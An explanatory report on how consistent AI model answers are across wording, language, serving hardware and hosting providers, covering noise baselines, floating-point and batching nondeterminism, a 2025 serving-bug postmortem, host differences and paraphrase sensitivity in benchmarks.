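# Consistency of AI Answers Across Wording, Language and Place of Deployment, and When Variation Is a Safety Failure

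## What does it mean for an AI system to answer consistently?

Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on large language models, which are computer programs trained on very large collections of writing to continue text. An assistant is consistent if it gives the same answer to the same question. Consistency matters because people ask one assistant the same questions in many wordings, in dozens of languages and from most countries, and do not always get the same answers.

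One person asks an AI system "How do I grow a cannabis plant at home?" and another asks "whats the easiest way to grow weed in my flat". These prompts differ in surface form, meaning the wording, spelling, formatting and tone of a prompt as distinct from what it asks. A third person asks in German, which changes the prompt language. Two others type the first English question letter for letter, one in Germany, which in 2024 allowed adults to grow up to three plants, and the other in Singapore, where growing even one is a serious crime.

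The answers could differ in their facts, such as what they say about light, watering or the law. One user might get instructions and another a refusal. The answers could also differ in values, with one treating the plant as a private choice and another as a danger to society. Their tone might be friendly or stern. Some of this variation is welcome, because the user in Singapore is better off with an answer that mentions the law there. But a user in Berlin who is refused only for using the word "weed" has reason to complain.

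### How a model produces an answer

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Sampling means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides every score by the temperature T before converting scores to probabilities, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. Suppose an answer can begin with "Sorry" or "Sure", and the odds at temperature 1 are 9 to 1 for "Sorry". They become 81 to 1 at temperature 0.5 and 3 to 1 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always chooses the most probable next token, which is called greedy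 decoding. This removes the deliberate randomness, but the hardware and software that run the model can still cause some variation.

A single answer is therefore one draw from a range of possible answers. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, formally describe a model as a probability distribution over outputs, given a prompt. They criticise the common practice of running a prompt once and treating the result as the model's behaviour.

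Refusals are generated text too, so for a borderline request it is more accurate to speak of a probability of refusal than of a decision. Developers train models to decline some requests, and *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) lists the usual methods: filtering the training data, fine-tuning for safety, and training on preferences between answers. Separate filters may also screen inputs and outputs. The training can fail through harmful compliance, when the system gives help its rules forbid, or through over-refusal, when it declines a request its rules allow.

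### What counts as the same question

In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed work published since 2019 and found no agreed definition of consistency. Under one of the most widely used definitions, a model is consistent if f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y mean the same thing, where f(X) is the model's output for the input X. Applying this definition requires someone to judge which inputs mean the same thing and which outputs are equal, and people can reasonably disagree about both.

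The first problem with inputs is deciding what counts as a paraphrase, a rewording meant to keep a prompt's meaning unchanged. A commonly accepted definition is "alternative expressions of the same meaning", which *SPARTA* (2025) calls too broad for reliable automatic checking. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, were stricter than most. They had one model write rewordings, discarded those that shared too many words with the original, asked a model whether each remaining one requested exactly the same information, and used a second program to test whether each version logically implied the other. Human annotators then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset, so a few per cent of the pairs remained doubtful even after filtering.

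Anonto and colleagues set a looser standard for their collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They accepted a rewording if its similarity in meaning to the original scored at least 0.60, on a scale where identical sentences score 1, and they deliberately made keywords milder or harsher. One objection is that a harsher keyword is evidence about what the user wants. Replacing "cannabis" with "weed" changes little, but many rewordings change more, and a model that responds differently to them may be interpreting the prompt correctly.

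*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) borrows from survey researchers, who have dealt with question wording for decades. It treats prompt variants as comparable only if they all measure the same thing, which requires the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. A variant that asks for a one-word reply fails this test if the original asked for an explanation.

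Translation makes the problem harder, because there is no neutral version to compare against. For *IndicSafe*, a safety test in 12 South Asian languages, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) told native speakers to preserve the intent of each English prompt and avoid literal translation. Where a prompt depended on a very local idiom or legal system, they substituted a more suitable local one. Reviewers checked 720 translations and replaced 28. These rules are sensible, but they preserve a prompt's purpose rather than its exact text, so a critic could always attribute a given difference in answers to the translation.

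Country poses a different problem. The two users in Germany and Singapore typed identical words, but "may I grow this?" implies "here". Whether they asked the same question depends on whether their location is part of it. Much of the later argument over fair adaptation, meaning differences in answers that a relevant difference in context justifies, depends on that point.

### What counts as the same answer

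Two answers almost never match word for word, so researchers compare meanings or categories. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) counts responses as consistent if they are "sufficiently similar", even when their structure differs. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) measures a distance between two outputs and calls them consistent if the distance falls below a chosen threshold, so the result depends on where the threshold is set.

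A model's measured consistency can depend heavily on how finely its answers are grouped, as Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) show in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*. They asked language models 24 questions about values in eight languages, using professional translations made for a European survey, and varied the order and labelling of the options. Each question had five options, most running from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, chose its most frequent option 59% of the time on average. When Labat and colleagues merged the options into agree, neutral and disagree, the figure for the same model rose to 77%. They argue that "agree" against "strongly agree" is a smaller inconsistency than "strongly agree" against "disagree". That is a fair reason to merge the options, but a researcher interested in strength of opinion would want the lower number.

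How consistent a model's refusals appear also depends on how its responses are grouped. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sorted the responses of four small open models to 876 harmful prompts into refusal, partial help and full compliance. On average, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label across 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random draws). Counting partial help as compliance reduced this to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal reduced it to 11.4%.

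The method used to sort answers adds its own errors. Larsen used another language model as the judge, and for one of the tested models, it gave identical responses different labels on 9 of 154 prompts. Crude text matching can add more errors. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared the rankings of four open models on ordinary benchmarks under different prompt templates. The correlation between rankings rose from 0.31 with rigid matching to 0.92 when a model judged the meaning of the answers. A good part of the apparent sensitivity to wording in that study came from the scoring.

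### The measures

A flip is a change in the category of an answer, such as from refusal to compliance, when only the context changes. The flip rate is the share of questions with at least one flip across the contexts tested. Some papers define the term differently. Faghih and colleagues, for example, use "flip rate" only for changes between correct and incorrect answers, measured against the majority answer over all wordings.

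Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of answers that differ. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) measures agreement instead, as the average similarity over all pairs, which also works for free text. Cross-language agreement is the share of questions that receive the same answer or safety label in every language tested. Entropy measures how evenly answers are spread across labels. Its formula is H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, in bits, where pₖ is the share of answers with label k. It is 0 if all answers have the same label and 2 bits if four labels are equally common.

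These measures can give very different impressions of the same data. The table applies them to one imaginary question asked once in each of 12 languages.

| Labels received | Same label in every language? | Pairwise disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 refusals | Yes | 0% | 0 bits |
| 11 refusals, 1 compliance | No | 17% | 0.41 bits |
| 6 refusals, 6 compliances | No | 55% | 1 bit |

Under exact agreement across languages, a prompt counts as a disagreement whether one language's answer differs or the answers split evenly. This helps explain the results in *IndicSafe*. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report exact agreement of only 12.8% for the same prompt and model across languages, but "consistency" scores of 58% to 85% for the ten individual models. The consistency scores must use a looser measure, since scores in that range cannot average 12.8%. The 12.8% figure has been repeated more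 than the others because it is in the abstract, but it does not mean that a typical pair of languages disagrees seven times out of eight.

Averages over many questions can hide flips. On one benchmark of common misconceptions, Faghih and colleagues found that a small Qwen model had exactly the same accuracy on the original wordings as on the majority answers over all wordings. The two answers differed for 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out.

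### The noise baseline

None of these measures alone shows whether the context caused the disagreement. Answers are random draws, so some would differ even if nothing changed. The noise baseline is the disagreement between repeated answers to the same prompt in the same context.

Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.9 in context A and 0.7 in context B. The contexts could be English and Hindi, or two wordings. If we sample one answer from each, the model refuses only in A with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and only in B with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the two answers disagree 34% of the time.

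Two answers from the same context disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% in A and 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% in B, for an average of 30%. So of the 34% disagreement between contexts, 30 points would occur even without a change of context, and the excess is 4 points.

That excess is the square of the gap between the two probabilities, (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, and this is no accident. Write p and q for the probabilities of refusal, and assume that the draws are independent:

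- Disagreement between contexts: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq
- Average disagreement within contexts: ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] = p + q − p² − q²
- Difference: p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

Raw disagreement thus overstates the effect of context, often by a lot. If p and q are both 0.5, answers disagree half the time even though context has no effect. The excess can also mislead, because squaring makes a gap look small. Here, 4 points of excess mean a 20-point drop in the chance of refusal, which may matter a great deal for a dangerous request. Squaring also discards the direction of the change, so a model that becomes more permissive in Hindi gets the same score as one that becomes stricter. It is safest to repeat each prompt several times in each context and report the two refusal rates alongside the disagreement.

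Measures that require unanimity need a baseline even more. If a model gives its usual label with probability 0.9 in each of 12 languages, all 12 labels will match only about 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28), even if language has no effect. *IndicSafe* used one answer per prompt at temperature 0.3, so an unknown share of the disagreement it reports is this kind of noise.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, similarly splits the total variance in test scores into variance between repeated answers to the same question and variance between questions. In comparisons of two models, the variance between repeated answers was typically larger, so averaging over repeats made the results considerably more precise. Studies without repeats can't separate the two, so *Brittlebench* (2026), which ran each prompt variant once, presents its estimate of the effect of wording as an upper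 bound.

The size of the baseline depends on the model, the settings and the quantity measured, so no single correction will work for every study. In Larsen's data, changing only the random seed flipped the label of 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. These models had 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading systems. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested more recent models, comparing ten runs of identical survey prompts at temperature 0.2. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 or higher, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on another. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, repeating each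 prompt 100 times. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in the ideas' originality and repetition explained 11%, but for the number of ideas, the prompt explained only 4% and repetition 34%.

### Consistent and wrong

An AI system can answer consistently and still be wrong. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, asked five small models medical exam questions in five styles at temperature 0. Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent model and the least accurate of those trained to follow instructions. On 77 of 200 questions from one exam, it picked the same wrong option in all five styles. Results from models this small don't indicate the error rates of current leading models, but consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy in those models either.

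Consistency carries some information about correctness. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) were more often right when their repeated runs followed similar paths, but on the hardest questions this relation reversed for three of the four models. Of 61 cases of consistent behaviour on those questions, 52 were scored as incorrect. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in an unexpected form, which leaves about 36 real errors that repeating the runs would not have exposed.

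An auditor can infer more from inconsistency than from consistency. If a question has one right answer and two replies contradict each other, at least one reply is wrong, and an auditor can know this without knowing the answer. Inconsistency is therefore an easy way to detect errors, provided the two users asked the same question, which the growers in Germany and Singapore perhaps did not. Refusals need separate treatment because a model that refuses everything is perfectly consistent. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) accounts for this in its survey data by recording the variation as undefined, instead of zero, when refusals leave fewer than two usable answers.

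## Why can the same prompt get different answers on different machines?

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even with greedy decoding, which should make its answers identical. The differences come from the serving stack, which is the hardware, numerical precision, software and routing that turn a model's weights into answers. Rounding errors mostly change an answer's wording, but they occasionally turn a refusal into compliance. Faulty software and poorly chosen settings do more damage, and can make the same model clearly worse for some users than for others.

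### How rounding changes an answer

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed count of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1004, rounds this to 1000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

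Actual number formats use binary digits. BF16, a 16-bit format that many companies use to run models, keeps the equivalent of between two and three decimal digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives one of the fullest accounts of the problem. In one of its tests, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, although the true total is zero.

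The order of addition depends on kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a graphics chip (GPU). A GPU has many cores working at once, and servers keep them busy by processing several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, a kernel can give each core its own row of numbers to add from start to finish. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each row among several cores and then adds their subtotals. In the example above, a single core gets 1000, but two cores get 1010 if one holds the 1000 and the other adds the two 4s.

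The number of people using a server at a given moment affects the arithmetic, because the server processes requests in batches and the batch size changes the rounding. No text leaks from one user's request to another's. Engineers say that such a system lacks batch invariance, meaning that a request's result can depend on how many other requests the server processes with it.

Thinking Machines Lab showed that processing a row of numbers alone gave a different result from processing the same row along with 2,047 others. Repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which cores finish, but that is mostly not the cause when running a finished model. The server's output is predictable to anyone who knows the whole batch, but it looks random to users because they see only their own requests.

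Most of these errors are too small to change any token, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model was choosing between "know" and "have". On one set-up, "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word. Because every later token depends on the text before it, the two answers could then become completely different.

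In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran four models on four types of chip, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei, and repeated each test 50 times, changing the other requests in the batch. The variation was similar in size for all the models and chips. It was substantial for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and tiny near 0 and 1.

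Rounding differences between machines can change the answer only when the model was already close to answering either way. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the gap between their scores. A small change δ in that gap changes p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01δ when p is 0.99. A model that is almost certain to begin its answer with "Sorry" will therefore do so on any machine.

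Rounding differences are more likely to change a longer answer. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, an answer of 20 tokens would change about 2% of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 63% of the time. Reasoning models are therefore more susceptible, because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

### How large the differences are

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The default software produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so the number of distinct completions is a poor measure of how often answers contradict each other.

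With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. To combine information from 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might divide them into as many equal pieces as the idle cores can use. A batch-invariant kernel always uses pieces of 256 tokens, with a smaller last piece for any remainder. This wastes some capacity. In a speed test with a smaller model, the default software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers and the batch-invariant version took 42, though its developers had put little effort into making it fast.

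Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes, all with greedy decoding. The worst case was a small reasoning model from DeepSeek on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

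The 9% figure is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups must have been larger. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. The same model's standard deviation was only about 1 point on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The two models that did not reason at length varied by less than 2 points even on AIME'24.

Individual answers varied much more than average accuracy. The reasoning model's text diverged between set-ups on over 90% of the 500 problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On AIME'24 in BF16, the length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. A company that charges by the token could therefore bill very different amounts for the same question.

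The higher precision of FP32 makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. This used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. Batch-invariant kernels make the errors the same every time without removing them, but they do not guarantee that two different types of GPU will agree.

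The evidence conflicts on which set-ups are the most stable. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues found more with larger ones. Yuan's team split each model across several GPUs and Fu's used only one, which may explain the conflict. An operator can't assume that a particular batch size is safe.

These effects are easiest to see at temperature 0. At higher temperatures they still shift the probabilities from which the software samples, so Fu and colleagues expect them to matter there too. But if a token's probability moves from 50% to 52%, the sampling itself still adds far more randomness than the shift. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME'24 problem, the reasoning model's average accuracy varied by less than 1 point between set-ups. It varied no less in FP32 than in BF16, which suggests that most of this variation was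 ordinary sampling noise.

### Does rounding change refusals?

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching alone can make a model help with a request it would otherwise refuse. The main experiment gave three small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) the same prompts at temperature 0 under different batch conditions, with batch sizes from 1 to 32. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and questions that invite biased answers. Prompts testing knowledge and reasoning served as a control, because if the labels assigned to the answers changed equally often for both kinds of prompt, the cause would be general instability rather than something specific to safety.

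Batching changed 0.51% of the safety labels and 0.14% of the capability labels. However, a program had assigned the labels, and when a reviewer read 63 apparent changes, only 17 were genuine. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as counting two differently worded refusals as a change. Correcting for these errors implies a safety rate of about 0.16%, close to the original figure for capability.

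An extension to 15 models also found no general tendency for safety to suffer more than capability. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often. The rate of safety label changes ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training did not predict it. How often batching changed a model's output at all was a better predictor (r = 0.91), and an operator can measure this easily. Of the flips with a clear direction, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

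Kadadekar also tested whether the other requests in a batch affect the answer and found no overall effect. However, the test could detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points, many times larger than the flip rates at issue. The study could confirm that the requests had run together in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 flips, 28 were towards compliance, the opposite direction from the 15-model result, but 31 flips are too few to settle which direction is more common.

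A final experiment gives the clearest evidence about the cause. Of 55 prompts that had flipped before, 22 flipped again with standard kernels and none did with batch-invariant kernels, which also kept the wording of every answer the same. So for these models and this software, the flips came from the order of addition. It is unknown whether the same rates hold for much larger models, which run across many chips. The corrected figure also depends on one reviewer's reading.

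Larsen found that 18% to 28% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label. That is far higher than the 0.16% rate, but the two studies measured very different things.

| | Kadadekar | Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Batch size, at temperature 0 | Random seed and temperature, from 0 to 1 |
| Models | 3 with 1–3 billion parameters | 4 with 7–12 billion parameters |
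| Prompts | Safety prompts and capability controls | 876 harmful requests |
| What counts as a flip | A different label under another batch condition | Any difference among 20 answers |
| Check on the labels | One person read 63 candidates | A second model judged two models' answers |
| Main result | 0.16% after correction | 18–28% |

Most of the variation Larsen found came from sampling at temperatures up to 1, which is meant to produce different answers. The counting method increased the measured variation further, because 20 answers are much less likely to all agree than two are.

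Even at temperature 0, where the seed should have no effect, 5% to 12% of Larsen's prompts changed label across five runs. Some of these changes came from real variation in the serving stack. One Qwen model gave identical text in all five runs for only 17.6% of prompts. Others came from the judge's errors, which caused at least 9 of that model's 81 flips. Having a separate label for partial help also made flips more likely, and unlike in Kadadekar's study, no person checked them.

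A test's overall flip rate also depends on how many borderline requests it contains. In a closer look at one Llama model, Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By that measure, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, and none of the requests about self-harm were. Developers have given models clear training on self-harm, whereas it is debatable whether quoting a song is harmful at all.

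Sampling gives someone seeking harmful help a much better chance than rounding does. Larsen found at least one compliant answer for 454 of about 3,500 combinations of prompt and model, and the median number of attempts needed for those 454 was two. A user can press "regenerate" instead of waiting for a busy server to change the batch size.

### When the serving stack breaks

Anthropic, which develops Claude, runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It offers them through its own service and two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes "strict equivalence standards" for this hardware. The aim is equal quality on every platform, which is a looser and more practical standard than identical text. Three overlapping bugs caused Anthropic to fall short of equal quality in August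 and early September 2025.

The first bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. It began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A user who reached a wrong server was also likely to be sent back to it with the next message.

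The second bug was a faulty setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious error.

The third bug began with rounding. Before sampling, the software shortlists the most probable tokens. Some steps on the TPUs calculated in 16 bits and others in 32, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out altogether. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in the shortlisting method. That method sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

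Exposure to these bugs depended on where a customer bought access. The routing bug peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI. These figures are not strictly comparable with the 16%, because that describes a single hour and the Vertex figure covers about three weeks, but the gap is still very large. The other two bugs did not affect the outside platforms. Someone who tested Claude on Vertex AI in those weeks would have had almost no chance of noticing the bugs.

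Anthropic's own evaluations missed it too. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores barely changed, and the evaluations were noisy enough to hide small declines. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, and users' complaints did not point to one cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. It also switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method for making the shortlist.

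Some users had suspected that Anthropic was lowering quality at busy times to save money, but the company said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. It reported no figures on refusals, so the case shows that quality was unequal but not whether safety suffered.

### One model, many hosts

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and dozens of companies sell access to the same model under the same name. These hosts choose their own hardware, precision and software. Willison (2025) reported in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that the testing company Artificial Analysis ran a mathematics test on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 11 hosts in August 2025. Six scored 93.3%, Microsoft Azure scored 80%, and one host that specialises in heavily compressed models scored 36.7%.

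Azure scored low because its servers ran an old version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, which ignored the user's setting for how long the model should reason. After Microsoft updated the software, the score rose to 93.3%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) turned such tests into a regular index. The company runs each model on its own machines according to the developer's instructions, then expresses each host's accuracy as a percentage of its own result. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists tests of tool use, hard reasoning and recall from long documents. The company repeats each test between 3 and 25 times to separate a host's effect from the noise baseline.

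The largest differences again came from settings. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 limited answer length so tightly that they cut the model off before it finished reasoning, and the strictest scored half the reference or less on the reasoning test. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b mishandled requests to use tools and scored 22% on that test, against 37% for the reference. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, though, matched the reference. In Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, a table of 15 hosts that the company keeps up to date, ten scored between 97% and 104% of the reference. Google Vertex scored lowest, at 78%.

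More sensitive tests find differences between almost all hosts. In *Ventor-QTest*, a study from the Chinese company Tencent, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent 12 fixed prompts to hosts of a DeepSeek model and compared how often each answer came back. All six outside hosts differed measurably from DeepSeek's own service. These differences had little relation to the hosts' scores on a test of graduate-level science questions.

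These differences may matter more in long tasks. On one host whose output was unusually erratic, the success rate in a test of computer tasks fell from 82.6% for the quarter of tasks that used the model least to 13.6% for the quarter that used it most. This is weak evidence, because tasks that need more steps are probably harder on any host, and the gap between this host and the others did not grow steadily with task length.

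A measurable difference can have causes ranging from honest to dishonest, according to Wu and colleagues. The host may use different kernels, or may quantize the model (store its weights in fewer bits to save memory) without telling customers. It may substitute a cheaper model, or recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the real model. An outsider who sees only the answers can't tell which of these happened.

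*KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, gives a more reassuring result on quantization. It flagged none of nine hosts that ran 8-bit or 4-bit versions as serving a different model. However, one host differed from others running the same DeepSeek model, and its stated 8-bit precision did not explain the difference, so customers can't rely on the precision label alone. *Token Arena* (2026), another benchmark of hosts, accepts a quantized version if the host labels it as such, but penalises a host that sells materially different outputs under the same name without notice.

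Very little of this evidence concerns safety. Li, He and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that compares hosts, say in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that hosts can differ in features such as safety filters. But their study measured speed, price and reliability, while Artificial Analysis measures ability. A host could match the reference on all of these tests and still refuse different requests. Kadadekar reports that quantization had much larger effects than batching on the same serving software, and advises operators to check quantization first.

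Some developers now give hosts a way to check their work. With Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the Chinese company Moonshot released tests that compare a host's results with those of Moonshot's own service. OpenAI has published a similar compatibility test for gpt-oss.

### Should identical prompts always get identical answers?

Thinking Machines Lab treats unexplained variation as a bug that engineers should fix. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They argue that a model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, so a company that tests only one fixed answer per prompt will miss rare but dangerous ones.

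Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time when the software samples. Greedy decoding might produce a refusal on every run, so a tester would record no risk. With 100 sampled answers, the tester would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one compliance, and with 300 the chance would be 95%. Joshi and colleagues add that if a jailbreak works on a fully deterministic system, it works every time.

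This is a good argument against testing with a single greedy answer, but not against batch-invariant kernels, which fix the arithmetic and leave the temperature unchanged. A tester can still draw 300 answers with 300 different random seeds, and can reproduce any answer exactly by reusing its seed. In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used its deterministic kernels with sampling to train a model on the model's own answers. Training collapsed partway through when the arithmetic differed slightly between generating the answers and training on them and nothing corrected for the difference, but it ran smoothly when the arithmetic matched exactly.

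The two sides disagree less than the title *Stochastic CHAOS* suggests. Joshi and colleagues distinguish identical text from stable probabilities and stable meaning. They accept that identical text is very useful for finding bugs and for some audits, but object to making it the general goal. For safety, the probability of a harmful answer matters more than its exact wording. But variation caused by server load is a poor way to study that probability, because testers can't control or repeat it.

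A more serious difficulty is that batch-invariant kernels slow down responses, and few companies will want to slow down every user's responses to make text reproducible. They could use these kernels only for testing, but then they would be testing different software from what users get. Kadadekar therefore recommends testing refusals with the batch settings and kernels used on the live system. A company can also use reproducible runs to find out why an answer changed, and repeat tests on the live system to find out how often answers change.

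## How much do answers change when only the wording changes?

In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that trivial changes to a prompt's formatting could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, according to Faghih and colleagues. A year later, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks and found that rewording changed both scores and model rankings, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

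In tests of newer models, rewording a question usually moves the average score by a few points but changes a much larger share of individual answers. Some of the reported changes come from faulty scoring or from rewordings that changed the question's meaning.

### New words and new sentence structure

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of changing words with the effect of changing sentence structure. It tested 23 models at temperature 0, from one with 0.3 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, SQuAD has questions whose answer is a phrase in a Wikipedia passage, and AMEGA has open-ended questions about medical cases.

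For the vocabulary changes, a Llama model replaced words throughout each question with synonyms, under instructions to keep the meaning and any technical terms. For the structural changes, a parser (a program that labels the grammatical parts of a sentence) identified which of eight transformations, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, each sentence allowed. The Llama model then applied one of these, picked at random.

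| Benchmark | Average drop, new words | Average drop, new structure | Rank correlation, new words | Rank correlation, new structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.7 points | 1.6 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The rank correlation is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The share of model pairs that swap places is (1 − τ)/2. There are 253 pairs among 23 models, so τ = 0.98 means two or three swaps and τ = 0.87 means about 16. Changing the words lowered scores most on MMLU, but the ranking of models changed least there because most models lost a similar amount. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th when the words changed.

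The 7.7-point drop probably overstates the effect of harmless rewording. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, the correct answer to a psychology question changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the name of Abraham Maslow's theory, so the new question is harder for anyone who studied the subject.

*Brittlebench* also tested Llama 3.3 70B, using GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. The model's score fell by 0.9 points on average under the worst of three kinds of paraphrase, compared with 9.3 points on the synonym version of MMLU. The two figures cover different sets of questions, but the gap suggests that renaming technical terms caused much of the larger drop.

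It may also explain why larger models lost more on MMLU than smaller ones (r = 0.84), although they lost less on the other two benchmarks. Kostić and colleagues conclude that size does not reliably make models more robust. However, removing the name of a theory can lower a model's score only if the model was able to use that name. The two weakest models scored just 13% and 26% on the original questions, so their scores had little room to fall.

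In *Brittlebench*, typing errors lower scores more than paraphrases do. Changes such as typos, split words and missing function words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 6.5 points and GPT-5's by up to 9.3, while paraphrases lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. These figures are the worst results within each type of change, which exaggerates the effect because one result would be the lowest by chance alone.

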